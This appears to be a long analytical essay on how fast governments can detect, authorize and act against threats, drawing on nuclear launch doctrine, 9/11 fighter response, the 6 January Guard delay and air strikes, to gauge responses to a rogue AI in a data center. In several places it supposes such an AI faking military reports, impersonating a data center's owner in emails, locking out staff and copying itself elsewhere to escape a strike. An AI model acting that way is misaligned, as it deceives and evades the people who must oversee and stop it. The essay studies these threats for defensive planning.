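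But if the country waits, the president could die before giving an order, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a valid one from a successor would be very hard. B therefore depends less on how many missiles survive than on whether someone with authority survives and can still reach the forces.

Chambers and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, would keep the option of a prompt launch. They argue mainly that an enemy who cannot rule one out has less reason to attack. The formula does not include this deterrent effect because it works before any warning arrives. Carter's defense secretary supported the option as a deterrent, and a directive under Reagan said that the United States should not rely on it but should keep Soviet planners uncertain. Chambers and colleagues also note that a president may always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering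 information.

This is true in principle, but the launch procedure may make it hard to do. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic nuclear forces, described a system built to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair says exercises still put the president under this pressure. Chambers and colleagues themselves recommend that the conference should not push the president to decide. They also recommend training advisers better, improving early warning and making communications harder to destroy. The change to communications would lower B, so it should appeal to critics as well.

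A proposal called "decide under attack" is meant to preserve the threat of retaliation without a rushed launch. The president would choose a response during the attack but order the forces to carry it out at a set later hour. The president would cancel the strike if the warning proved false, but it would go ahead if the president died. Falcone and colleagues, who favor the idea, concede that an enemy might fake a warning on several systems at once and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel the strike. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because it could weaken deterrence and unsettle allies, as he argues in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

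Making missiles slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads elsewhere, could backfire. In a crisis, both sides might race to put the warheads back, and whichever side was behind would be tempted to strike first. Brown prefers to leave some forces on alert but have the military plan and train for retaliation over days.

### Keeping humans in the decision

Machines could shorten the chain further by taking over the decision. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision with Perimeter, a system it deployed in 1985. At the start of a nuclear war, Perimeter would have launched missiles that carried radio equipment instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces from high altitude.

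In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, says that US policy already ruled out handing this decision to AI.

The agreement covers the decision but not the information it is based on. Dumbacher expects AI to enter early warning, intelligence and nuclear planning, and sees the main danger as false information reaching the people who decide. Falcone and colleagues explain that early warning is a hard case for AI because real attacks are so rare that developers would have to train the software largely on simulations. The software would also be right almost every day just by reporting no attack, so its operators might come to trust it too much. Petrov doubted his satellite partly because he knew it was new. An officer who saw only the software's conclusion, and not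 the raw data, would have less evidence for judging a warning.

The agreement also covers only nuclear weapons, so it would not rule out a system that drops conventional bombs on a data center as soon as software reports a rogue AI there.

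## Fighters on alert and the shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Air forces also keep some conventional weapons ready to use within minutes. Fighters on quick-reaction alert stand armed at an air base day and night with their crews nearby, and take off less than 15 minutes after an alarm, according to NATO. Unlike nuclear missile crews, alert pilots regularly carry out real orders. NATO fighters took off more than 500 times in 2025 to deal with possible threats, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank*.

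### From the alarm to the takeoff

When radar operators see a suspicious aircraft, air traffic controllers first try to reach it by radio. If nobody answers, military commanders can send fighters to look at it. In Europe, three operations centers, in Spain, Germany and Norway, monitor up to 30,000 aircraft movements a day. The center in charge of the area chooses which base sends the fighters (NATO, 2026). More than 32 bases have fighters on permanent alert, according to a NATO video text published by the 340th Flying Training Group, a US Air Force unit.

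Crews can beat the 15-minute limit. Air & Space Magazine's *Scramble!* gives an eyewitness account of two Spanish fighters taking off from a base in Lithuania in 2017, eight minutes after the alarm. But this speed requires people to stay on duty for long periods. A British pilot interviewed in Forces News' *Primed and ready to protect Nato airspace* describes 24-hour shifts during which nobody goes home. Turkey sent 76 people to Estonia in the summer of 2026 to keep five F-16s ready for four months, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish F-16s Take Over the Baltic Watch*.

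In North America the alert fighters belong to NORAD, the air defense command that the United States and Canada run together. The number of American bases with fighters on alert has followed the perceived threat. The official inquiry into the 2001 attacks put the Cold War peak at 26, although a retired general recalls "well over 100" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD*. In the 1990s some Pentagon officials wanted to close them all. By September 2001 seven were left, each with two fighters that could take off in under 15 minutes, so 14 aircraft guarded the whole country. A year later there were more than 30 sites, according to the magazine's *Noble Eagle Without End*. By 2013 there were about 16, according to an unofficial count in its *Noble Eagle Flies On*, because neither NORAD nor the Air Force would comment. A force on alert against rogue AI would probably face budget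 cuts too after a few quiet years.

### Four hijackings and nine minutes of warning

On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four airliners within about 75 minutes. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report, reconstructs the military response almost minute by minute.

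Under the rules at the time, a controller who suspected a hijacking had to report it to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command center for a fighter escort, the command center would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense, and the approval would pass down through NORAD. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. The procedure was designed for hijackers who would be easy to find and would not crash the plane on purpose.

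In the table, "military" means NORAD's sector headquarters in Rome, New York, which was responsible for all four flights. It had fighters on alert at two bases, Otis in Massachusetts and Langley in Virginia.

| Flight | Hijackers take over | Military told | Fighters ordered up | Fighters airborne | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46 (Otis) | 8:53 | 8:46:40 |
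| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | None for this flight | Otis pair already up | 9:03:11 |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, as missing | 9:24 (Langley), because of a false report | 9:30 | 9:37:46 |
| United 93 | About 9:28 | 10:07 | None for this flight | Langley pair already up | 10:03:11 |

The sector had nine minutes' notice of the first crash and no notice that hijackers had taken the other three planes. (The Commission's summary gives 9:15 for the report on United 175, which would be even later.)

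The fighter crews accounted for only seven of the 39 minutes between the hijacking of American 11 and the fighters' takeoff. For ten minutes the controller handling the flight thought he was dealing with a technical failure, until he heard a hijacker's voice on the radio. The news took another 13 minutes to reach the air defense sector, even though controllers in Boston skipped the official channels and phoned the military themselves. The sector's commander immediately sent the Otis pilots to their aircraft so they could prepare while he called his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch. Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The order went out eight minutes after Boston's call, and the fighters were airborne seven minutes after that.

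A direct flight to New York would not have got the Otis fighters there in time either. They had no target, because the hijackers had switched off the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, and the sector sent them to wait off Long Island. When they later headed for Manhattan, they covered 115 miles in 12 minutes. At that speed, they would have flown the 153 miles from Otis in 16 minutes and arrived at 9:09, six minutes after the second crash.

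Nobody asked the military for help with United 93. Controllers in Cleveland knew of a bomb threat on the plane by 9:32. At about 9:36 they asked the FAA's command center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command center told them that the decision had to be made by people far above them. Thirteen minutes later it raised the question with FAA headquarters, where an official replied that "everybody just left the room."

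### Chasing a plane that had already crashed

The Langley fighters took off to stop American 11, which had hit the World Trade Center more than 40 minutes earlier. At 9:21 the FAA in Boston told the sector that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. Boston had heard this from FAA headquarters. The Commission never found out who made the original mistake.

The error soon looked better supported than it was. On a Pentagon conference call at about 9:30, the officer in charge announced that somebody had just confirmed that American 11 was in the air. NORAD agreed, but it was only repeating what the FAA had told it. Every confirmation went back to one mistaken report. Missile warning crews require two independent sensors to guard against this problem. The FAA could not correct the error on the call because operators had trouble with the equipment and with finding secure phone numbers.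 An FAA representative joined at 10:17, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

Meanwhile, American 77 flew toward Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. Its controller in Indianapolis had seen it begin to turn before its signal vanished, and believed it had crashed. He and his managers searched to the west, where it had been heading, but it had turned back east. The sector learned the flight was missing only because someone there phoned Washington's controllers to ask about American 11. Two minutes later, Boston reported an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. The sector then discovered that the Langley fighters were flying out over the Atlantic. Their takeoff order did not give the target's location or distance, so the pilots had followed a standard departure route. They were about 150 miles away when American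 77 hit the Pentagon.

The sector had failed at both parts of identification. It was looking for the wrong plane and did not know where the right one was. The report about American 11 was an honest mistake, yet a single phone call from a trusted office was enough to send up two fighters. An AI that could imitate a controller's voice or write into a military chat channel might produce such false reports on purpose.

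### The order that never reached the pilots

Before the attacks, military planners understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order a pilot to shoot down an airliner. President George W. Bush was in Florida that morning and then aboard his plane. Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. Both remembered agreeing that fighters could shoot, in a phone call Cheney placed soon after he reached the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. The Commission found no written record of this call.

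United 93 crashed at 10:03, but the Secret Service still believed it was approaching, probably because the agency relied on an FAA display of the plane's projected path. Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that the plane was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney gave permission "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing," his chief of staff said. Bush confirmed the order by 10:20.

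Passing the order on took far longer. An officer at the White House had told the Pentagon's command center by 10:19, but the sector's staff first read of it in a chat message at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. They were confused about what it meant, and their commanders did not pass it to the pilots, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The Langley pilots over Washington had instructions only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots had the order.

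By then other fighters were taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, under different instructions. A general there had received them by phone from a Secret Service agent, who was relaying what a colleague at the White House said the vice president wanted. The general told the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward that they could decide for themselves when to fire. There is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about these aircraft that morning. They circled over Washington at the same time as another group of armed fighters, which was not free to fire.

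The delay may also have saved lives. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard a report of another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot it down. The aircraft was a medical helicopter, and the pilots overhead might have fired at it if they had already received the order.

The Commission doubts NORAD officials' later claim that they would have stopped United 93 if its passengers had not. The plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, and the sector heard of the hijacking at 10:07. That would have left 6 to 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission, pass the order on and intercept. Sending Cheney's order from the White House to the sector took at least 16 minutes by itself. Tapes and logs also disproved what the officials told the Commission in 2003, that the sector knew of the hijacking at 9:16, which was before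 it happened.

The passengers on United 93 acted faster than the military because they were already aboard and needed nobody else's approval. They learned from phone calls what the other hijackers had done, voted on whether to attack, and stormed the cockpit 29 minutes after the takeover.

### Who may give the order now

NORAD used to look mainly outward for Soviet aircraft, and now also watches for threats from inside the United States and Canada. The fighters at Andrews went on alert for the first time after the attacks. The authorization chain also became shorter. Later in September 2001, the Pentagon disclosed that Bush had allowed two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down themselves if there was no time to reach him or the secretary of defense. This pre-delegation covered a single, well-understood situation.

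European governments kept more control. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Procedure* explains that in a proven hijacking, authority over the fighters passes from NATO to the country concerned. Over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely on allied fighters, national governments also had to agree before a pilot could fire at other intruders. This changed after Russian jets spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025 and military drones from the war in Ukraine repeatedly strayed across the border. At a summit in July 2026, the allies gave the authority to fire to NATO's top commander in Europe, who can delegate it to the pilot through the operations center in Germany, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. The new mission began on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence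 mission*. Politicians no longer have to be consulted before a pilot shoots down a drone, though countries may still restrict what their own jets do.

An interception over Lithuania on 15 September 2026 took less than an hour and a half. A drone crossed from Belarus after midnight, and an Italian fighter shot it down near Kaunas, the country's second-largest city, before The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) appeared at 1:31 a.m. Lithuanian time. Officials had not yet determined the drone's origin. Later that day Italy's defense minister said only that it was "most probably" Russian, according to CNA's *Italian NATO fighter jet shoots down stray drone over Lithuania* (2026). The pilot needed to know where the drone was and that it carried no people, but not who had sent it.

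Permission to fire does not help much if nobody can find the target. On 27 November 2026 a drone briefly entered Latvia. NATO fighters took off, and Latvia launched an interceptor drone. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the interceptor returned to its launch site and that the intruder's origin and fate remained unknown.

Großwald points out that the new rules also shift the blame for a mistaken shot from a national government to NATO's military command. *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated center for the study of air power, argues that modern air combat leaves no time for political approval during an engagement, so governments should settle the rules beforehand. This is convincing for drones but less so for airliners, where the pilot may have to kill the passengers to save people on the ground.

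### Weapons that fire without a separate order

Even a pilot with standing permission to fire would be too slow against some threats. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters a second just above the waves may first appear on a warship's radar when it is 27 kilometers away, 90 seconds before impact. Many warships therefore carry a rapid-firing gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defense. Phalanx has its own radar and can find, track and shoot at a missile automatically. It works at ranges of a kilometer or two, when the missile is about five seconds away. The crew supervises it and can stop it, but has no time to approve each shot. Instead, the captain gives the crew permission beforehand to switch on the automatic mode.

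Navies can accept this because the gun's radar provides the information needed to decide whether to fire. Few harmless objects fly low and straight at a warship at such speed, and there are usually few bystanders at sea. Waiting could lose the ship. A missile carries no people, so the worst outcome of shooting is a wrong classification.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to judge the warning. They trusted it and fired, killing both airmen. The radar had measured the jet's flight correctly, but the designers had written the rules for classifying missiles so broadly that the jet matched them.

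A rule for attacking data centers automatically would be far more error-prone than one for shooting down missiles. Radar can measure a missile's speed and course, but no sensor outside a data center can measure whether the software inside is following its owners' instructions. People would also have more time to check before attacking a data center than before intercepting a missile that could arrive in 90 seconds.

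### What alert fighters could do about a data center

Fighters on alert could reach many data centers quickly. At the speed of the Otis pair, a fighter would cover 200 miles in 21 minutes. If it took off within 15 minutes of the alarm, it would arrive within about 36 minutes.

The pilot could do very little about servers in a building. Pilots begin an interception by looking at the aircraft and trying to talk to its crew, and a pilot could not learn from either who controls the servers. Fighters on air defense alert normally carry missiles for use against other aircraft. An F-16 also has a cannon, which could damage transformers or cooling equipment outside the building, but it holds only about 500 rounds, enough for five seconds of firing. If backup generators and some of the cooling survived, the computers would keep running. The Estonian Defence Forces note that F-16s can also attack ground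 targets, but ground crews would first have to load bombs, and planners would have to prepare a strike.

The pilots would also lack permission. The rules that NATO and the United States have adopted since 2001 let commanders order attacks on aircraft in flight. None covers an attack on a building full of civilian workers in the commander's own country, so the request would go to political leaders, who would be considering it for the first time.

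Alert fighters would be more useful if a rogue AI used drones, for example to keep repair crews or soldiers away from a data center it had seized. The pilots train for this kind of airborne target, and under the 2026 rules in the Baltic states they could shoot a drone down without first learning whether a person or an AI was flying it.

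## Troops at home and the National Guard on 6 January 2021

Unlike fighter pilots on alert, soldiers can enter a building and switch off the machines inside. Much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and the biggest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, about an hour's drive from Washington. On 6 January 2021, American soldiers had to reach a building in Washington itself, the Capitol, after supporters of President Donald Trump broke in to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. The District of Columbia National Guard arrived nearly four hours after the Capitol's police chief asked its commander for help, even though its armory is only about two miles away.

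### Orders that slowed the Guard in advance

Washington's mayor had asked for soldiers to direct traffic and manage crowds at Metro stations. On 4 January Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller approved 340, including a quick-reaction force of 40 at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. According to the House January 6th Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, the soldiers needed Miller's personal permission to carry batons or to physically engage protesters except in self-defense. The quick-reaction force could be used only as a last resort.

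The next day Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy, who supervised the D.C. Guard on Miller's behalf, kept for himself the decision to use the quick-reaction force. He also demanded to see a concept of operations, a plan of what the soldiers would do, before they moved. These conditions were the opposite of pre-delegation. Major General William Walker, who commanded the D.C. Guard, thought they defeated the force's purpose: "They're no longer quick. It's just a reaction force."

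McCarthy and Miller had reasons for their caution. During the protests of summer 2020, commanders had given many orders orally, which was fast, but one helicopter pilot believed his mission was to fly low over protesters to scare them off. Officials also feared that Trump might use troops to stay in power. Miller later testified that he had not wanted soldiers at the Capitol before the attack because people might have thought they were part of a coup.

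### From the request to the arrival

The Department of Defense's *Planning and Execution Timeline* (2021) gives these times for the afternoon:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the request to Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 1:49 | Capitol Police chief Steven Sund asks Walker for immediate help | 0 |
| 3:04 | Miller approves calling up the whole D.C. Guard | 75 |
| 4:32 | Miller approves sending it to clear and secure the Capitol grounds | 163 |
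| 5:02 | 154 soldiers leave the armory | 193 |
| 5:40 | They arrive | 231 |
| 6:14 | Police and soldiers hold a line on the west side | 265 |
| 8:00 | The Capitol Police declare the building secure | 371 |

On these figures, the drive took 38 minutes, about a sixth of the total, and getting permission took 163 minutes. Detecting the attack and identifying the attackers took almost no time. Miller had reports by 1:05 that the crowd was moving toward the Capitol, and television viewers could see who was attacking and where.

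The Guard prepared while the decision to deploy it was still being made, and was ready well before that decision came. Colonel Craig Hunter, the senior Guard officer on the streets, learned of the break-in at 2:12 from a soldier watching CNN on his phone. Five minutes later he told the quick-reaction force to put on its gear and board its bus, and it was ready by 2:50. Guard officers had also quietly loaded riot gear, including the forbidden batons, into the vehicles of the soldiers on traffic duty. Hunter estimates he could have had 135 soldiers equipped and walking toward the Capitol by 3:40.

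McCarthy knew none of this. After Miller's first approval, he spent about 25 minutes assuring members of Congress that help was coming, then drove to the city's police headquarters and wrote a plan there. Walker and Hunter both say that they never received it, and that the soldiers followed the plan Hunter had already made with the police.

Miller and McCarthy also understood the 3:04 approval differently. Miller has since said that Walker could have left at once and that he would "love to know" why Walker didn't. McCarthy thought the approval let him, as Army secretary, decide when to send the soldiers. The Pentagon's timeline supports McCarthy, because it shows Miller giving a second approval at 4:32, which would have been unnecessary if the first had allowed Walker to leave.

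### Conflicting accounts of the order

William J. Walker told the Senate that permission reached him at 5:08, three hours and 19 minutes after Sund's call, and that his soldiers arrived at 5:20 (*Testimony of William J. Walker*, 2021). Good Morning America reported in *Lawmakers grill officials on Jan. 6 timeline for deploying National Guard* that his account conflicted with the testimony of the Pentagon's representative, Robert Salesses, who had not been on the calls.

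The *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021), by the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, concluded that the department had responded appropriately. It says McCarthy phoned Walker at about 3:05 and again at about 4:35. Walker denies that either call took place. McCarthy says that at 4:35 he had Brigadier General Chris LaNeve, who was standing next to him, give the order to go, but LaNeve says he heard McCarthy give it.

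Notes by Walker's aide have an entry for 4:37 with LaNeve's name, the number 150 and the meeting point. Some message therefore probably reached the armory then, but nobody there acted on it as an order. At about 5:09 the Army's chief of staff walked past a video screen, was surprised to see Walker still sitting there, and told him to go.

The travel time is also disputed. Walker's times imply a 12-minute journey. The commander of the quick-reaction force says the buses left at 5:15 and reached the police parking lot at 5:55, 40 minutes later. He texted Hunter at 5:29 that they seemed to have pulled into the wrong lot, so the soldiers were probably near the Capitol by then but could not yet help the police. They also had to wait for the Capitol Police to swear them in. Most of the fighting was over by the time they started work, and the police had them guard people under arrest.

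Investigators disagree more about motives than about the length of the delay. The January 6th Select Committee called it unnecessary and unacceptable, but blamed military procedure, caution and poor communication, and found no evidence that it was intentional. Republican Representative Barry Loudermilk, who led a later House inquiry, argued in the Committee on House Administration's *DoD Inspector General Concealed January 6 Evidence* (2024) that the Pentagon had delayed the Guard on purpose. In March 2026 the Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January 6, 2021 (2026), which Loudermilk chairs, asked the inspector general for a corrected report, noting that even McCarthy did not claim to have placed the two phone calls himself. Walker's lawyer, Colonel Earl Matthews, had already attacked the original report's accuracy in *An Analysis of a Recent DoD Inspector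 General Investigation and Other Matters* (2021), objecting even to the word "protest" in the report's title.

The restrictions of 4 and 5 January were deliberate. They show that the Pentagon wanted tight control over the soldiers, but not that anyone wanted them to arrive late.

### The law behind the chain of approvals

Governors command the National Guard in their states. The District of Columbia has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president, who has delegated control to the secretary of defense, who delegated it to the secretary of the Army. The mayor can only ask for help. A law passed after the attack lets the chief of the Capitol Police ask the D.C. Guard for help directly, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Loudermilk targets Liz Cheney, calls for more probes of Jan. 6* (2024). Before that, the chief needed a board's consent. Sund says he first sought that consent at about 12:58.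 If he had been free to call Walker then, he would have gained at most 51 minutes, and the Pentagon would still have had to approve.

Governors can act quickly within their own states. On 6 January the governors of Virginia and Maryland ordered Guard troops to mobilize at 3:32 and 3:47 p.m. But Acting Defense Secretary Miller approved sending them into Washington only at 5:45, and the Pentagon did not expect the Maryland soldiers until the next day. Most Guard members have civilian jobs and must first get to their armory.

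A further barrier is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act does not apply to Guard soldiers under a governor's command, but it does once the president takes them into federal service. The Justice Department treats the D.C. Guard as a militia outside the act, even though it serves under the president.

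The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against an insurrection when a state asks for help, as California did during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. The president may also act without a request if unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must order the insurgents to disperse by proclamation, and issuing one can take minutes. Deciding whether the act applies to a rogue AI could take much longer, since Congress wrote it with crowds and rebels in mind. A president might argue instead that stopping the AI is national defense rather than law enforcement. That argument would be easier to maintain if a foreign state were behind the attack, but investigators might not know for days whether one was.

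Under the Pentagon's rule on immediate response authority, a local commander may send troops to save lives or prevent great property damage if a civil authority such as a mayor asks for help and there is no time to wait for approval. The commander must report this up the chain of command and may not use the troops to compel civilians to do anything. Walker considered sending troops without permission on 6 January, and asked his staff whether they should "just deploy now and resign tomorrow". His lawyer advised against it, but Walker says he would have done it anyway if his superiors had not restricted him in writing.

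### Reaction forces since 2025

The Guard has since expanded its standby forces. In October 2025 its leaders ordered every state to train troops for riots and have them ready to deploy at hours' notice, according to Air Force Times' *National Guard told to create quick reaction forces for civil unrest* (2025). The states already had such forces, as ABC News (2025) noted, and the new plan gave them more people and training. Several units with similar names exist or have been on the drawing board:

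| Force | Size | Published readiness |
|---|---|---|
| National Guard Reaction Force | 23,500, mostly 500 per state | Hours' notice, fully operational by 1 April 2026 |
| Federal quick-reaction force | 200 | Able to respond within 24 hours, ready from 1 January 2026 |
| Standby force in a plan reported in August 2025 | 600, half in Alabama and half in Arizona | First 100 to leave within an hour |

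The sizes and starting dates of the first two come from internal documents described in Star Tribune's *Pentagon readying thousands of Guard 'reaction forces' as U.S. mission widens*. The 24-hour figure comes from Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon readies National Guard 'reaction force' to respond to protests*. The Washington Times (2025) reported the August plan, which the Pentagon had not publicly acknowledged.

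The readiness times in the table start with the order. The 40 soldiers at Andrews were on their bus 33 minutes after Hunter's call on 6 January, faster than any of those times, but then waited more than two hours for permission. The new forces also learn to use shields, batons, stun guns and pepper spray. They could hold a crowd back from a data center but would need an engineer to tell them what to switch off.

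The October 2025 orders left out the D.C. Guard, but Washington has had soldiers on its streets. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Hegseth adds more Humvees, patrol cards and boats to DC Guard mission* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them more vehicles and boats in November 2026. The soldiers could drive to many of Virginia's data centers in about an hour. But Virginia's governor does not command them, so using them there would require an agreement between governments or a federal legal basis.

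### Why cutting the power does not stop a data center at once

Attackers used explosives against data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, but a data center can be stopped without them. The obvious alternative is to cut the electricity supply, though operators design their sites to survive losing it.

When the grid fails, batteries immediately take over and power the computers for some minutes. Diesel generators usually start within a minute and replace the batteries, and they normally run the cooling as well. Many sites store enough fuel for one to three days and have contracts for more. If a utility disconnected a site with two days' fuel at noon on Monday, the computers might keep running until noon on Wednesday, or longer if a tanker could reach the site. Some operators install less backup for AI training, because they can resume an interrupted run from a saved copy. Some new sites have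 their own gas turbines, so they depend little on the utility.

Disconnecting the network would work faster against an AI that was attacking other computers. The AI's own machines would keep running, but it could no longer send commands to other computers or copy itself elsewhere. Large sites have several connections from different companies, so somebody has to know about every connection.

### When the owner agrees

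If the owner wants the data center off, the site's staff are the best people to do it. Large sites have technicians on duty day and night. They can shut down the computers with software and disconnect the network. If an AI has locked them out of the controls, they can turn off the grid supply, batteries and generators by hand. They know which equipment supports which hall, and they need only the owner's permission. An orderly shutdown also preserves the records that investigators will want.

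Soldiers would help if something kept the staff out, such as armed people working for the AI. Police would usually get there first, and with the owner's consent they could enter without a warrant. A governor could then send the Guard. A mayor could also ask a nearby military commander for immediate help if lives were in danger. Because the owner had agreed, the soldiers would not be compelling anyone.

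The table compares the options. Only the Guard's times come from published figures. The others are rough estimates.

| Who acts | Time to get started | Permission needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's staff | Minutes if they are on site | The owner's | The AI may have locked them out |
| Power utility | Minutes after it decides | A contract, a grid emergency or an official order | Backup power |
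| Police | Minutes to reach the site | The owner's consent, a warrant or an emergency | They need technical help |
| National Guard | An hour to a day after the order | The governor's or the president's | Few soldiers are on standby, and they need technical help too |

### When the owner refuses or cannot be reached

An owner might refuse because the warning looks wrong and a shutdown would cost millions of dollars. Many data centers rent space to several companies, so the building's owner may not control the computers, and the managers of the company that does may be asleep in another time zone. A capable AI could make this worse by answering officials' emails in the owner's name.

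Police would then look for a legal way in. Judges can issue warrants by phone, sometimes within an hour, and officers may enter without one if they reasonably believe that somebody inside is in immediate danger. It is less clear whether they could switch off a working data center because its computers were causing harm elsewhere. A utility would be similarly unsure whether it could cut the power. A 2025 Texas law requires the largest new power users to install equipment that allows them to be disconnected remotely, but it is meant for electricity shortages.

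The president has limited power to take over private property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do it. A ruling that takes eight weeks comes far too late to protect an owner from a shutdown that takes hours, but fear of a later ruling can still slow officials down. Walker said that when he considered moving without approval, his lawyer asked, "What if you get sued?"

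One afternoon in 2021 gives little basis for estimating how long permission to send troops into a data center would take. Fear of a coup slowed the decision that day and might play no part in an AI crisis. In summer 2020 the same chain of command had worked quickly, with McCarthy at Walker's side every day. On the other hand, Sund was asking for help at his own building, against attackers everyone could see. An official who wanted to send soldiers into a data center over its owner's objection would first have to persuade a governor or president that the software inside was dangerous. If the governor refused, the president could try to send troops anyway, but courts might intervene, as they did over the Guard deployments to Chicago and Portland in 2025.

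## Long-range strikes from the order to the impact

Missiles and bombers can reach a data center in a hostile country, where police officers and National Guard soldiers can't go. On 21 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers attacked underground nuclear sites in Iran after an 18-hour flight from Missouri. The 18 hours cover only the travel step, and the Americans had started on the earlier steps in 2009. The flight time therefore doesn't show that the United States could destroy any data center on Earth within a day, even though an ordinary building is an easier target than a bunker inside a mountain.

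### Fifteen years of work before an 18-hour flight

That year, intelligence officers showed photographs of a large construction site in the mountains at Fordo to an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The analyst and a colleague spent the next 15 years studying the site's geology, ventilation shafts and electrical equipment. They soon realized that the United States had no bomb that could reach the halls inside. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* describes how they then worked with industry on the GBU-57, a bomb weighing more than 13 tonnes. Engineers ran hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-scale bombs on realistic targets.

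Moving the forces took days. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and over the following days the US Air Force sent more than two dozen tanker aircraft across the Atlantic. President Trump had approved an attack plan by 18 June but held back the final order. On 19 June the White House said he would decide within two weeks.

The bombers left Whiteman Air Force Base at 12:01 a.m. on 21 June, according to the radio station WWBL. Other B-2s flew west over the Pacific as decoys, while the strike force refueled several times crossing the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, CBS News reported. At about 5 p.m. Eastern time, a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, according to Iran Watch's transcript of the Pentagon briefing, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The first bombs fell on Fordo at 6:40 p.m., and the attack on all three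 sites was over by 7:05 p.m. It involved more than 125 aircraft and 75 precision weapons, according to OPB's *Pentagon says Iranian nuclear capabilities are 'devastated' after U.S. strikes* (2025).

The shortest route from Missouri to Fordo is about 11,000 kilometers, or 12 hours at 900 kilometers an hour, but it crosses Russia. The longer route, the refueling and the need to meet escort aircraft at an exact time account for the other six hours. A president can call the bombers back until shortly before they drop their bombs, which is one advantage they have over a faster missile.

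Finding out what the bombs had achieved took much longer than dropping them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the next morning that Iran's nuclear ambitions were "obliterated". Two days later, journalists obtained a preliminary, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that the strikes had set the program back by only months. The CIA director replied that rebuilding would take years, and in early July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. International inspectors could not settle the matter, because Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. They also could not establish what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of which Iran may have moved before the attack. An AI that expected a strike could likewise copy itself to another data center, without using trucks that a satellite could photograph.

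### Shayrat: 69 hours, of which one was flight

The cruise missile strike on Syria's Shayrat airbase in April 2017 had a much shorter lead-up. At about 6:40 a.m. on 4 April, a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. American officials compared the victims' symptoms with radar tracks that led back to Shayrat, while the Pentagon drew up options. Trump approved the strike at around 4 p.m. Washington time on 6 April. Two destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean began firing 59 Tomahawks at 7:40 p.m., and the missiles hit about an hour later, at 3:40 a.m. Syrian time on 7 April.

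| Step | Fordo, 2025 | Shayrat, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | By 2009 | Hours after the chemical attack |
| Identification | 15 years of study | Within two and a half days, at a base already well known |
| Decision | Eight days after Israel's first strikes | About 64 hours after the chemical attack, including identification |
| Preparation | Years for the bomb, days for the tankers | Under four hours after approval |
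| Travel | About 18 and a half hours | About an hour |
| Effect | Bombing over in 25 minutes, damage still in dispute months later | Minutes, but aircraft used the base again within a day |

Shayrat was also a deliberate target in most respects. American planners knew where the hangars, fuel stores and radars stood, and the ships were already within range. They still had to establish who had carried out the 2017 chemical attack. They did this faster than international investigators, who needed proof that would stand up in public and did not blame the Syrian government until late October, more than six months after the missiles landed.

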